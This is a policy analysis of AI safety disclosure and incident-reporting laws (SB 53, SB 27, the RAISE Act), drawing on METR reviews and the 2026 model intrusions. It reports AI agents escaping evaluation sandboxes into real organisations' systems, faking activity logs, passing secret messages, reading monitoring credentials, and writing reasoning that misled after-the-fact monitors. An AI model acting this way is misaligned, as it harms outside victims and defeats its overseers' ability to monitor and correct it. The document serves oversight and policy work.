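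Even a perfect trial measures only how much the model helps. To estimate the risk of misuse, a developer also needs to know how many groups would attempt an attack and how many would get past its safeguards. In the simplest case:

extra attacks per year = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × increase in the chance of success

Suppose that 10 groups a year try to use a model to carry out an attack, 5% of them get past the safeguards, and the model raises a group's chance of success from 1% to 5%. The model would then add 10 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every 50 years on average.

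These numbers are invented, and real ones would have wide ranges. If there could be 1 to 100 attempts a year, 1% to 50% of them could get past the safeguards, and the increase in their chance of success could be one to ten percentage points, the estimate would range from one extra successful attack every 10,000 years to five every year. Capability tests narrow only the range for the increase in the chance of success.

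A company can test its safeguards by paying people to defeat them, but it also has to know that the safeguards are working outside the test. A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had missed. The company then revised its earlier assessment of some chemical and biological risks, even though the models' abilities had not changed.

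Misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, requires no attacker, so the developer has to estimate the model's own behavior, including in situations its tests don't cover. Models may behave differently during tests, and METR's *Notes* reported in November 2026 that recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

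Anthropic's August 2026 report shows how long the argument from capability to risk can be. It has 186 pages, and the section on misalignment alone depends on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. Others concern whether the company's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved. Anthropic states its conclusion in words rather than numbers, and this time it raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low".

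In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with that conclusion but doubted much of the argument for it. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

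Their reason for agreeing that the risk is low matters more than the agreement. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion may not hold for the next model, and a regulator told only that the risk is "low" would not know that.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they couldn't check its claims against the company's underlying data. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but made no redactions. After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

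METR, which had far more access, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If well-informed people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, a report that gives only the developer's answer leaves out the evidence a regulator needs to judge that answer.

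### Is it too early to require figures?

Some critics think AI capability is too poorly understood for a number to mean much. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of it has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do, so there is no sound scale for claiming that one model is a big improvement on another. Other objections concern the tests. About a third of METR's tasks have public solutions, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, so a model may have seen some of the answers in training. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the time-horizon work, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that many people overstate the measure's precision.

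Good test results may also exaggerate how useful a model is in practice. METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam had to convert scores from a different index into time horizons, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

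These are good reasons not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of danger, but weaker reasons to let companies keep the scores private. Naam himself wants companies to publish more, and he criticises Anthropic for redacting evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Measurements improve when other people can examine them, which is the case for requiring disclosure now. METR publishes its data and code, which allowed Fithian and ErnestScribbler to redo its analysis and find problems with it. Developers' reports have improved in the same way. After METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, the company sent back a revised version in March 2026. In May, METR found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise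 that one too.

Risk reports can also reveal facts that test scores would not. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of such reports but concluded that they disclose a good deal that companies would not otherwise publish. In one of his examples from the August report, AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. SB 53 is meant to generate this kind of evidence, though Ziosi and colleagues add that California must strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

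The supporters of disclosure have the better argument about methods and results. A weak test does less harm if the company describes it fully, because others can then discount it or suggest a better one. But the critics are right that numbers reported without their uncertainty can mislead. A 12-hour horizon looks like a firm measurement even when the true figure could be five hours or 66.

### What a statute can demand

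| Required report | Example | Can developers supply it now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Six attempts at each of 200 tasks, with human times for comparison | Yes | Doesn't show whether the model is dangerous |
| Result | A 12-hour horizon | Yes | May look more precise than it is |
| Result with uncertainty | 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 | Yes, for tests the developer can repeat | Leaves out some errors, such as a poor choice of tasks |
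| Probability of harm | A 0.1% chance of catastrophe in a year | Only as a judgement | Depends on inputs that nobody can measure well |

SB 53 requires developers to summarize their results. Legislators could reasonably require them to report the method and the uncertainty too, since a developer needs both to interpret its own tests. They could also ask whether testers used a version of the model without safeguards, because removing safeguards can completely change a result.

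A probability of harm could still be useful if the law treated it as a judgement. The developer would give a range and list the assumptions that affect it most, and a regulator could ask why two companies made different assumptions about, for example, the number of likely attackers. A legal limit on the probability would be a mistake, because a company could meet it by choosing more optimistic assumptions. If companies prefer words to numbers, the law could define the words, so that "low" means the same range in every report.

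SB 53 already gives developers some protection for honest mistakes. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company therefore has little to fear from publishing a careful estimate that turns out to be wrong. The exemption also makes it difficult to penalise a company whose estimates are consistently towards the reassuring end of the reasonable range.

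The trade associations that opposed SB 53 called the quarterly summaries unnecessary and a target for hackers, and they objected to publishing sensitive details. The claim that the summaries are unnecessary is weak while models are improving so fast. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by almost 80% between quarterly summaries and about tenfold between yearly ones. A developer whose internal models rarely change can choose a longer schedule, provided it is reasonable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that regular assessment of internal use is at least possible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in that pilot, which covered one month of risk from AI agents working inside the companies. Because METR did the assessing, the pilot doesn't show how easily the companies could do it themselves every quarter.

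The risk of theft is real, but its size depends on what the summaries contain. Cal OES needs to know which risks a developer assessed, what it concluded and how sure it is. It doesn't need a list of the requests that get past the model's safeguards, which an attacker would want most. The act also allows only staff with a specific need to see the summaries to have access to them.

The objection to publishing sensitive details is stronger, because a full account of a safeguard's failures would help people exploit them. Publishing test questions would also spoil the tests, since a developer could train its next model on the answers, deliberately or by accident. Publishing the number of tasks, the margin of error or the names of the outside evaluators would cause neither problem. A statute could require developers to publish these details and give the rest to the regulator in confidence.

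SB 53 makes developers explain their redactions in public documents, but a developer can leave something out of a confidential summary for Cal OES without saying so, as long as the summary isn't materially misleading. The Legislature could correct this with a short list of required contents, including the models covered, the tests used, the results with their uncertainty, and any important evidence left out.

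## Which safety incidents can developers detect, and how fast can they report them?

Developers can usually report a safety incident within days of noticing it, but they may take months to notice. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that one of its models had broken into other organisations' computers in January. California's SB 53 didn't require a report of that intrusion, or of the similar ones that OpenAI and Meta disclosed, because its definitions mostly depend on death, injury or very large losses.

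### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Each combines something a person can observe with something the developer has to infer.

| Incident | What someone has to observe | What the developer has to infer | Who would probably notice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, model weights that results in death or injury | Unauthorised access to the weights, and an injury | That the access led to the injury | Security staff for the access, police or hospitals for the injury |
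| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Mass casualties or enormous damage | That the model materially contributed | The public, but probably not the model's part in it |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | A model acting outside its developer's control, and an injury | That the developer had lost control, and that this caused the injury | The victims or the developer |
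| Deception of the developer to get around its controls or monitoring | Misleading output or records | That the model was deceptive, and that this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The developer, if anyone |

Security staff might detect a theft of model weights within hours, but they can't see what the thief does with the copy. Investigators could link the theft to an injury only if they found the stolen model or recognised its output.

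Everyone would notice a biological attack that killed more than 50 people, but few people could tell that an AI model had helped. The evidence might be in the developer's records of a user's conversations, if it had kept them. The developer would then have to decide whether the help was material, and whether the attacker could have found much the same information elsewhere. The harm also seems to count only if it reaches the scale in the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which for damage means more than $1 billion. On that reading, a developer would not have to report a cyberattack by its model that did $900 million of damage, if nobody was hurt and the model hadn't deceived the developer.

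AGORA's copy of the act does not define loss of control. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes the risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Under that description, an agent that goes far beyond its instructions but stops when staff switch it off might not count as loss of control.

Deception is the only category that requires no harm, and it is the hardest to establish because much of the evidence comes from the model itself. In one of the intrusions Anthropic disclosed, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was working in a simulation, although it had reached the real internet. To find out whether the model believed this, Anthropic's researchers reran it from various points in the record with altered evidence, questioned it afterwards and analysed its internal activity. The analysis of internal activity weakly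 suggested that the model's statements might not match its internal state. After weeks of work with full access to the model, the researchers were still uncertain.

Automated monitoring has a similar weakness. When Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the intrusions, those that block dangerous actions as they happen worked reliably. But monitors that review the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

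Three of the categories require death or injury, which makes them easier to apply because people can usually agree on whether someone was hurt. The requirement also keeps the number of reports small, but it excludes most near misses, which the EU Code defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The deception category covers some near misses, but only if the developer concludes that the event shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The act doesn't specify a baseline for the increase or how large it must be.

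### The intrusions of 2026

Events in 2026 tested these definitions. In each case below, models taking a cybersecurity test reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company noticed | When it told the public | Did SB 53 require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July, linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 21 July | No, according to Cal OES, though the text is arguable |
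| Three intrusions by Claude models | The earliest in April | 23–24 July | 30 July | No |
| A fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | 9 September | No |

The OpenAI case comes closest to requiring a report, but Jonathan Snow, a senior official at Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the act covers only incidents that cause injury or catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

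That explanation leaves out the deception category and makes the exclusion sound broader than it is. The act excludes deception only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to see whether the models would deceive OpenAI. In late August, after the hearing, METR and the research group Redwood Research published an independent investigation. They found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also read credentials for one of OpenAI's security monitoring tools.

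Faking logs looks like a deceptive way to subvert monitoring. OpenAI's duty to report the incident would then depend on whether it demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, and a developer could have argued either side in good faith. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier, vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. He is probably right, since that bill didn't require actual harm.

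The Claude cases are clearer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic reported no injuries and found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight, so these cases fit none of the four categories.

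Meta said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had also hacked real systems during testing, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover that case either. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Without an injury or catastrophic damage, SB 53 would require Google to report this only if Gemini had deceived Google itself in a way that showed a much greater danger.

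Companies disclosed these events without a legal duty, but most of the disclosures followed outside pressure, so they don't show that a duty is unnecessary. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's announcement. According to Mission Local, the public learned from Reuters, not from OpenAI, that the company's agents had hijacked a German website in May.

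### Who noticed

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems on its own, but it could not tell whose models were behind it. When Anthropic contacted two of the three organisations affected by the first Claude intrusions, neither had noticed anything. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's own testing. Victims and outside testers are therefore useful sources of reports, but a state that relied on them alone would miss many incidents.

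Developers can detect incidents by searching their own records, but the Anthropic cases show that a search can miss some. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found three intrusions within two days. It missed a set of runs that also had internet access, one of which contained the January intrusion. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four intrusions and nothing else as serious.

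So a large developer can look for this kind of incident across nearly everything its models do, but SB 53 doesn't directly require it to. The law requires the developer's safety framework to describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, but the developer can choose a weak method. The EU Code goes somewhat further. Its signatories commit to checking outside sources, such as media and police reports, and to making it easy for users and other companies to report incidents.

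Slow detection also limits how much a shorter deadline can speed up reporting. At least six months passed between the January intrusion and its discovery. If SB 53 had covered the intrusion, replacing California's 15-day deadline with New York's 72-hour one would have brought the report forward by only 12 days.

### When the clock starts

The deadlines differ in length and in what sets them running.

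| Law or code | Event | Deadline | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Any critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| RAISE Act | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that one has occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the danger |
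| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | The same |

The 24-hour warning goes to the police or another suitable authority. In New York, it doesn't replace the ordinary report, according to Wiley Rein, a law firm, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's analysts read SB 53 the same way.

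A company that has discovered the facts of an incident can still put off determining that one occurred, because determining requires a decision. New York's reasonable-belief test prevents that delay, but California's wording is less clear. City & State (2025) reads it as requiring a report only once an incident has definitely taken place. A developer might know every relevant fact about a model's deception and still spend weeks deciding whether the risk was materially higher. California's act doesn't specify whether the developer counts as having discovered a critical safety incident during those weeks.

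According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken over an internal system, and they shut it down. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

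The table gives the date a report would have been due, counting from each possible starting point and assuming, for illustration, that the law covered the events.

| What OpenAI knew | Due after 72 hours | Due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: unusual activity linked to a test | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July: agents had taken over an internal system | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: a probable link to Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

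The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. A report filed at a 72-hour deadline, counted from the 5 July discovery, would have reached the state three days before the compromise began, while one filed at a 15-day deadline would have arrived a week after it ended. An official who read the earlier report could at least have asked why testing had resumed. If the deadlines had run only from 20 July, neither would have given any warning.

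Another question is whose knowledge counts as the company's. OpenAI reported that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July, although other staff had seen earlier messages in May. A law could treat a company as knowing what its technical staff know. That would encourage companies to pass warnings upward, but it would also penalise a company for not reporting a clue that only looked important later.

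Starting the reporting deadline when a developer suspects an incident produces more false alarms, and a regulator with a small staff may struggle to pick out the serious reports. This still seems worthwhile for cyberattacks, because an attack may still be under way. The EU Code takes this approach and covers cases in which a developer suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused a breach. Its five-day category fits the 2026 intrusions far better than anything in SB 53, though it is less clear whether the Code applies to an internal prototype such as the one behind the OpenAI incident.

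New York's shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference in these cases even if the RAISE Act had been in force, because the act covers nearly the same four categories of incident as California's law.

### Are 15 days enough to establish the facts?

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected that SB 53's 15-day deadline left no flexibility for an investigation. They wrote that even if the deadline was reasonable in general, a company might not know all the facts by then. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its September 2025 analysis that a developer can revise its report if it learns more.

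The associations were right that findings change as an investigation proceeds. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that, ten days after its first announcement, OpenAI had found more affected organisations and services. OpenAI published its technical report in late August. Anthropic revised both its count and its explanation. In July it described the intrusions as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September it had concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their targets were real, and had acted recklessly. It said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs.

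But a first report doesn't need all the facts. On California's form, a developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI published a basic account two days after it detected suspicious activity, and Anthropic did so a week after it began its review. Both could have filled in the form well within California's 15 days, and OpenAI could also have met New York's 72-hour deadline. Anthropic could probably have met it too, since it identified its first three intrusions on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July.

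The only difficult item on the form is the explanation of why the incident qualifies. When an incident qualifies because of deception, it can take developers more than 15 days to work that out. A form that let them report a suspected incident would solve this problem.

Under both state laws, a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to. An early, reassuring account such as Anthropic's July explanation could therefore remain the state's only record. The EU Code requires more follow-up. The initial report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response, and the developer notes anything it does not yet know. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days after that. California could make corrections compulsory and still keep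 its 15-day deadline.

### Lessons from nine other industries

Other dangerous industries have dealt with near misses for decades. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It uses earlier research to identify seven ways in which reporting systems differ, including who reports, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity and what happens after a report. It then classifies systems from each industry by these features and draws lessons for AI.

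Their framework counts both near misses and events that cause harm as incidents. It treats hazards, meaning faults that have not yet led to an event, as a separate category. A badly configured test environment is a hazard. If a model uses it to enter a stranger's computer but does no damage, that is a near miss. SB 53 does not require developers to report either a hazard or a near miss unless the deception category applies.

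Wei and Heim also distinguish between reporting systems for learning and those for holding companies accountable. Few systems do both well, because the two aims require opposite designs. A company has little reason to volunteer a mistake to an agency that may fine it. Wei and Heim suggest building separate systems, such as a confidential, voluntary one for learning and another that lets the public prompt an investigation. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes, each for a different group, such as pilots, flight attendants or technicians.

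Multiple reporting channels also catch more incidents. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the aviation agency's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied only 7% of the reports in the database but added information to another 7% that someone else had also reported. Similarly, in the Hugging Face case, the victim saw the attack first and OpenAI could explain it.

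Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established reporting systems, so their study can show how those systems work but not how many accidents they prevented. Its evidence is also limited for AI because a wildlife strike is much easier to recognise than a deceptive model.

The state laws give developers little legal protection when they report near misses. New York and California both exempt incident reports from public-records requests but let officials share them with other parts of government. According to IRMI, the New York office that receives a report must consider passing it to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. A company that voluntarily reported a near miss might therefore give the state evidence that it had broken its own safety framework. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident under the EU's AI Act is not an admission of wrongdoing, though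 act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. A state could go further and bar prosecutors from using a voluntary report as evidence, while letting them prove the same facts from other sources.

The EU Code does not require developers to report near misses separately. A developer includes patterns of near misses when it reports a serious incident, and a near miss can require it to update the risk report it has already given the EU's AI Office. The office eventually receives the information, but the short deadlines for reporting actual harm do not apply.

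A duty to report every near miss would be too broad for AI. If developers had to report each sign that a model had reached the internet, Anthropic's search alone could have produced millions of reports. A narrower duty would cover any case in which a model gains unauthorised access to a system outside the company. It would have covered the intrusions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed. Developers wouldn't have to prove an injury or work out what the model believed. They would still need some judgement, for example to decide what counts as access, but much less than the deception category requires. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 since the attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

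### How many reports California has received

Cal OES's reporting portal page does not show how many reports the agency has received. The agency's first yearly summary is due from January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the act.

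California's first summary may contain very little, since by Cal OES's reading even the Hugging Face attack was not reportable. A total of zero could mean that no critical safety incidents happened, that developers failed to detect them, or that developers detected them but did not report them. Members of the public can also submit reports through the portal, but Cal OES doesn't have to review those reports, and the summary covers only incidents it has reviewed. A report from a victim such as Hugging Face could go uncounted.

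## Can developers track their use of compute and how much research AI does?

Developers can track compute allocation well, because their data centre software already records which jobs use which chips. But the percentages depend heavily on the unit of measurement and the categories, and SB 27, the California bill that would require developers to report these percentages, would let each developer choose much of the method. AI's share of research is harder to measure. In 2026, different measures gave very different impressions of one company, Anthropic, and the most careful measurement took a team of outsiders 11 weeks.

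### Why legislators want these figures

AI developers use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. If each model speeds up the work of building the next, progress could keep accelerating, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Existing duties run on fixed schedules, so if the pace of progress doubles, each of SB 53's quarterly summaries of internal use will have to cover as much change as six months used to bring.

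Compute allocation could give an earlier warning. AI agents that do research need chips, so a company that moves chips from serving customers to running research agents may be about to speed up its research. Outsiders might not notice for months because they would see no new product.

Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 on 7 December 2026. He was also a joint author of the 2025 chatbot law, which lost its provision for counting conversations about suicide. White quotes him in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* as saying that AI's "capabilities are outpacing our ability to control it". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside him, said competition was keeping companies from adopting safety practices that already exist.

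### What SB 27 would require

The bill's main duties apply to a "very large frontier developer". Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describe this as a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Becker said the bill would cover the five companies moving fastest, without naming them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

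These companies would publish "frontier visibility reports" on their models' capabilities, their compute allocation and staff surveys about how much AI helps with the work. The bill would also cap the percentage of compute that a company can spend on frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. After the last change to a frontier model's weights, the company would have to wait before using the model to automate frontier research. During the wait, it could still train the model further, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security. The bill does not yet set the percentage or the length of the wait.

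| Date | What would start |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | The cap on research compute and the waiting period |
| July 2027 | Cal OES's power to limit the pace of AI progress in other ways, or to require a minimum share of compute for safety |
| 1 October 2028 | Independent verification of the reports |

Cal OES would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. Before imposing its own limits, it would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal.

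The dates leave an 18-month gap in which the state would enforce a cap using figures that nobody outside the company has checked. Lifland and colleagues point out that the regulator would have no power to audit the figures itself during that time. If models' time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR found in November, they would grow 32-fold in the 18 months before verification began.

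The bill's fines might deter some cheating in the meantime. The maximum is $1 million per violation per day, or a percentage of worldwide revenue if that is higher, and the bill leaves the percentage blank. A company that broke the cap every day until October 2028 could face a fine of about $550 million or more. But a verifier could confirm the violations only if the company had kept its records, so the bill should at least require companies to keep them from the first day of the cap.

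### Four answers to one question

A large developer shares its chips among many teams, using a program called a scheduler. For each job, the scheduler typically records which chips the job used, when it started and finished, and who submitted it. The developer can assign each project to a category and add up the chip-hours. It can then compare the total with the chip-hours it had available. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so if its jobs add up to 60 million, the other 12 million were idle, under repair or missing from the records.

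Choosing what to add up is harder. Suppose a developer uses 50,000 chips for research and 50,000 newer chips to serve customers. Each research chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, rents for $2 an hour, and achieves 40% of its peak speed. Each newer chip has a peak speed of 2 × 10^15 operations per second, rents for $3 an hour, and achieves only 10% of its peak speed. Chips that serve customers often run far below their peak because a model writes its answers one token at a time, and the chip spends much of that time waiting for data from memory.

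| What the company adds up over 30 days | Research | Customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 36 million | 36 million | 50% |
| Rental cost | $72 million | $108 million | 40% |
| Operations the chips could perform at peak speed | 1.3 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 33% |
| Operations the chips actually performed | 5.2 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 67% |

All four percentages are correct. Lifland and colleagues criticise SB 27 because it counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. If that includes choosing between peak and actual operations, this company could report either 33% or 67% for the same month. Only the lower figure would be legal under a 50% cap.

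A company could also lower its reported share by running research on its older chips. If the company in the example moved research to the newer chips, research would make up 67% of peak operations instead of 33%, though it would still use half the chips. Some of that difference is real, since faster chips get more research done. But part of a newer chip's advantage may come from less precise arithmetic, which is more useful for answering customers than for some kinds of training. Lifland and colleagues note that companies with a wider mix of chips can exploit this more.

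The EU's 30% tolerance for estimates of training compute is acceptable for a threshold because few models are close to it. The same tolerance would not work for a cap, since a company that wants to do as much research as possible will aim to finish each month just below the limit. An error of a few percentage points could then determine whether the company had broken the law.

California could solve most of the problem by publishing a standard speed for each type of chip, all at the same precision. Companies would multiply their chip-hours by those speeds instead of choosing between peak and actual operations, and the state could add new chips to the list as they came out. The rule should also say whether idle chips count toward the total. If research uses 30 million of the 60 million chip-hours in use in the earlier example, its share is 50% without idle hours but 42% of all 72 million hours.

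### Research, safety or serving customers?

Many jobs fit more than one of the categories in SB 27's reports. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it more useful and less likely to do something dangerous. Testing a model for dangerous abilities also shows its developer where the next model could improve.

Suppose that 10,000 of the 50,000 research chips in the example are training a model to follow instructions. Research takes 50% of the company's chip-hours if it classifies this project as research, but 40% if it classifies it as safety work. Cal OES could also set a minimum share for safety, so a company could move below the research cap and towards the safety minimum by relabelling one project, without changing anything its staff do.

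A rule that classified each job by its main purpose would be simple, but it would depend on the company's account of its own motives. It would be better for companies to report mixed work on a separate line. The company in the example would report 40% for research, 10% for mixed work and 50% for customers, and the regulator would know that the research share was between 40% and 50%. Legislators would still have to decide whether the cap applied to the lower or the upper figure.

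A verifier could check the labels by picking, say, 300 jobs at random, with larger jobs proportionally more likely to be picked, and comparing each label with the project's code and documents. If 30 labels were wrong, about 10% of the company's chip-hours would be mislabelled, give or take three percentage points. This would be much easier than sampling chatbot conversations about suicide, because mislabelled jobs are probably more common than those conversations and reviewers wouldn't need to read users' private messages.

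Serving customers may hide the most research, although it looks like the simplest category. A start-up could use a large developer's newest model for AI research, and the compute would count as serving a customer. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would get back to the developer. They also worry that a company could do its research with models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, because the cap and the waiting period cover only models above that threshold. Efficient new models of that size may already outperform the older, larger ones that a waiting period of several months would allow, so Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

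Enforcing the waiting period requires different records. A developer can easily log when it last changed a model's weights, but it is harder to track what its staff then use the model for. An engineer might use a new model to fix a customer's app and the company's training software on the same day. Lifland and colleagues call the bill's definition good but somewhat vague, and think it might need more detail to be enforceable.

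### How much of the research does AI do?

Compute records show how many chips research uses, but not whether people or AI systems are doing the research. At least four measures are meant to show this.

| Measure | What it describes | Figure for Anthropic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code | Share of code contributions written by AI | Over 90% in September 2026 | Counts routine code and important ideas alike |
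| AI-led work | Share of research and development that AI leads under human supervision | 26% in August 2026 | The company's own models supplied the ratings |
| Staff surveys | Employees' estimates of how much AI helps them | Depends on the question | People misjudge their own speed |
| Acceleration | How fast models improve compared with an earlier period | About 2 times in October 2026 | Includes causes other than AI |

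The figure for code comes from an Anthropic securities filing that Infobae reported in October 2026. It is easy to collect but says little about the speed of research. If coding used to take a share s of researchers' time and AI makes it k times faster, research as a whole speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

If coding took 40% of the time and is now ten times faster, research is only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would be less than 1.7 times as fast, because people would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. The measure is also close to its maximum. A rise from 90% to 95% could accompany a large change in how the company works, or almost none.

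In September, Anthropic published a figure for the share of work that Claude leads, which had been under 1% in February. This figure comes closer to what legislators want to know, but it depends on what counts as leading a project and how much weight large projects get relative to small ones. A model that rates work by other versions of itself might also share their mistakes about what matters. Independent reviewers could rate a random sample of the same projects and publish how often they agreed with the model, but they would need access to the company's internal work.

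SB 27 would make companies survey their staff. Surveys are easy to run and can cover work that never appears in a code repository, but employees may sincerely report the wrong number. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. The trial shows that people can be wrong even about the direction of the effect. Models have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown itself may not apply to today's researchers.

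Surveys also need careful wording. A researcher who used to make one chart a day and now makes ten with AI could truthfully report working ten times as fast, though the nine extra charts may be worth very little. If the state used the answers to tighten limits on research, employees who own shares in the company would have a reason to understate how much AI speeds up their work. The state could reduce both problems by writing the questions itself and having an outside body collect anonymous answers.

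### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR started by measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving, then looked for the causes. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for 11 weeks, ending on 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

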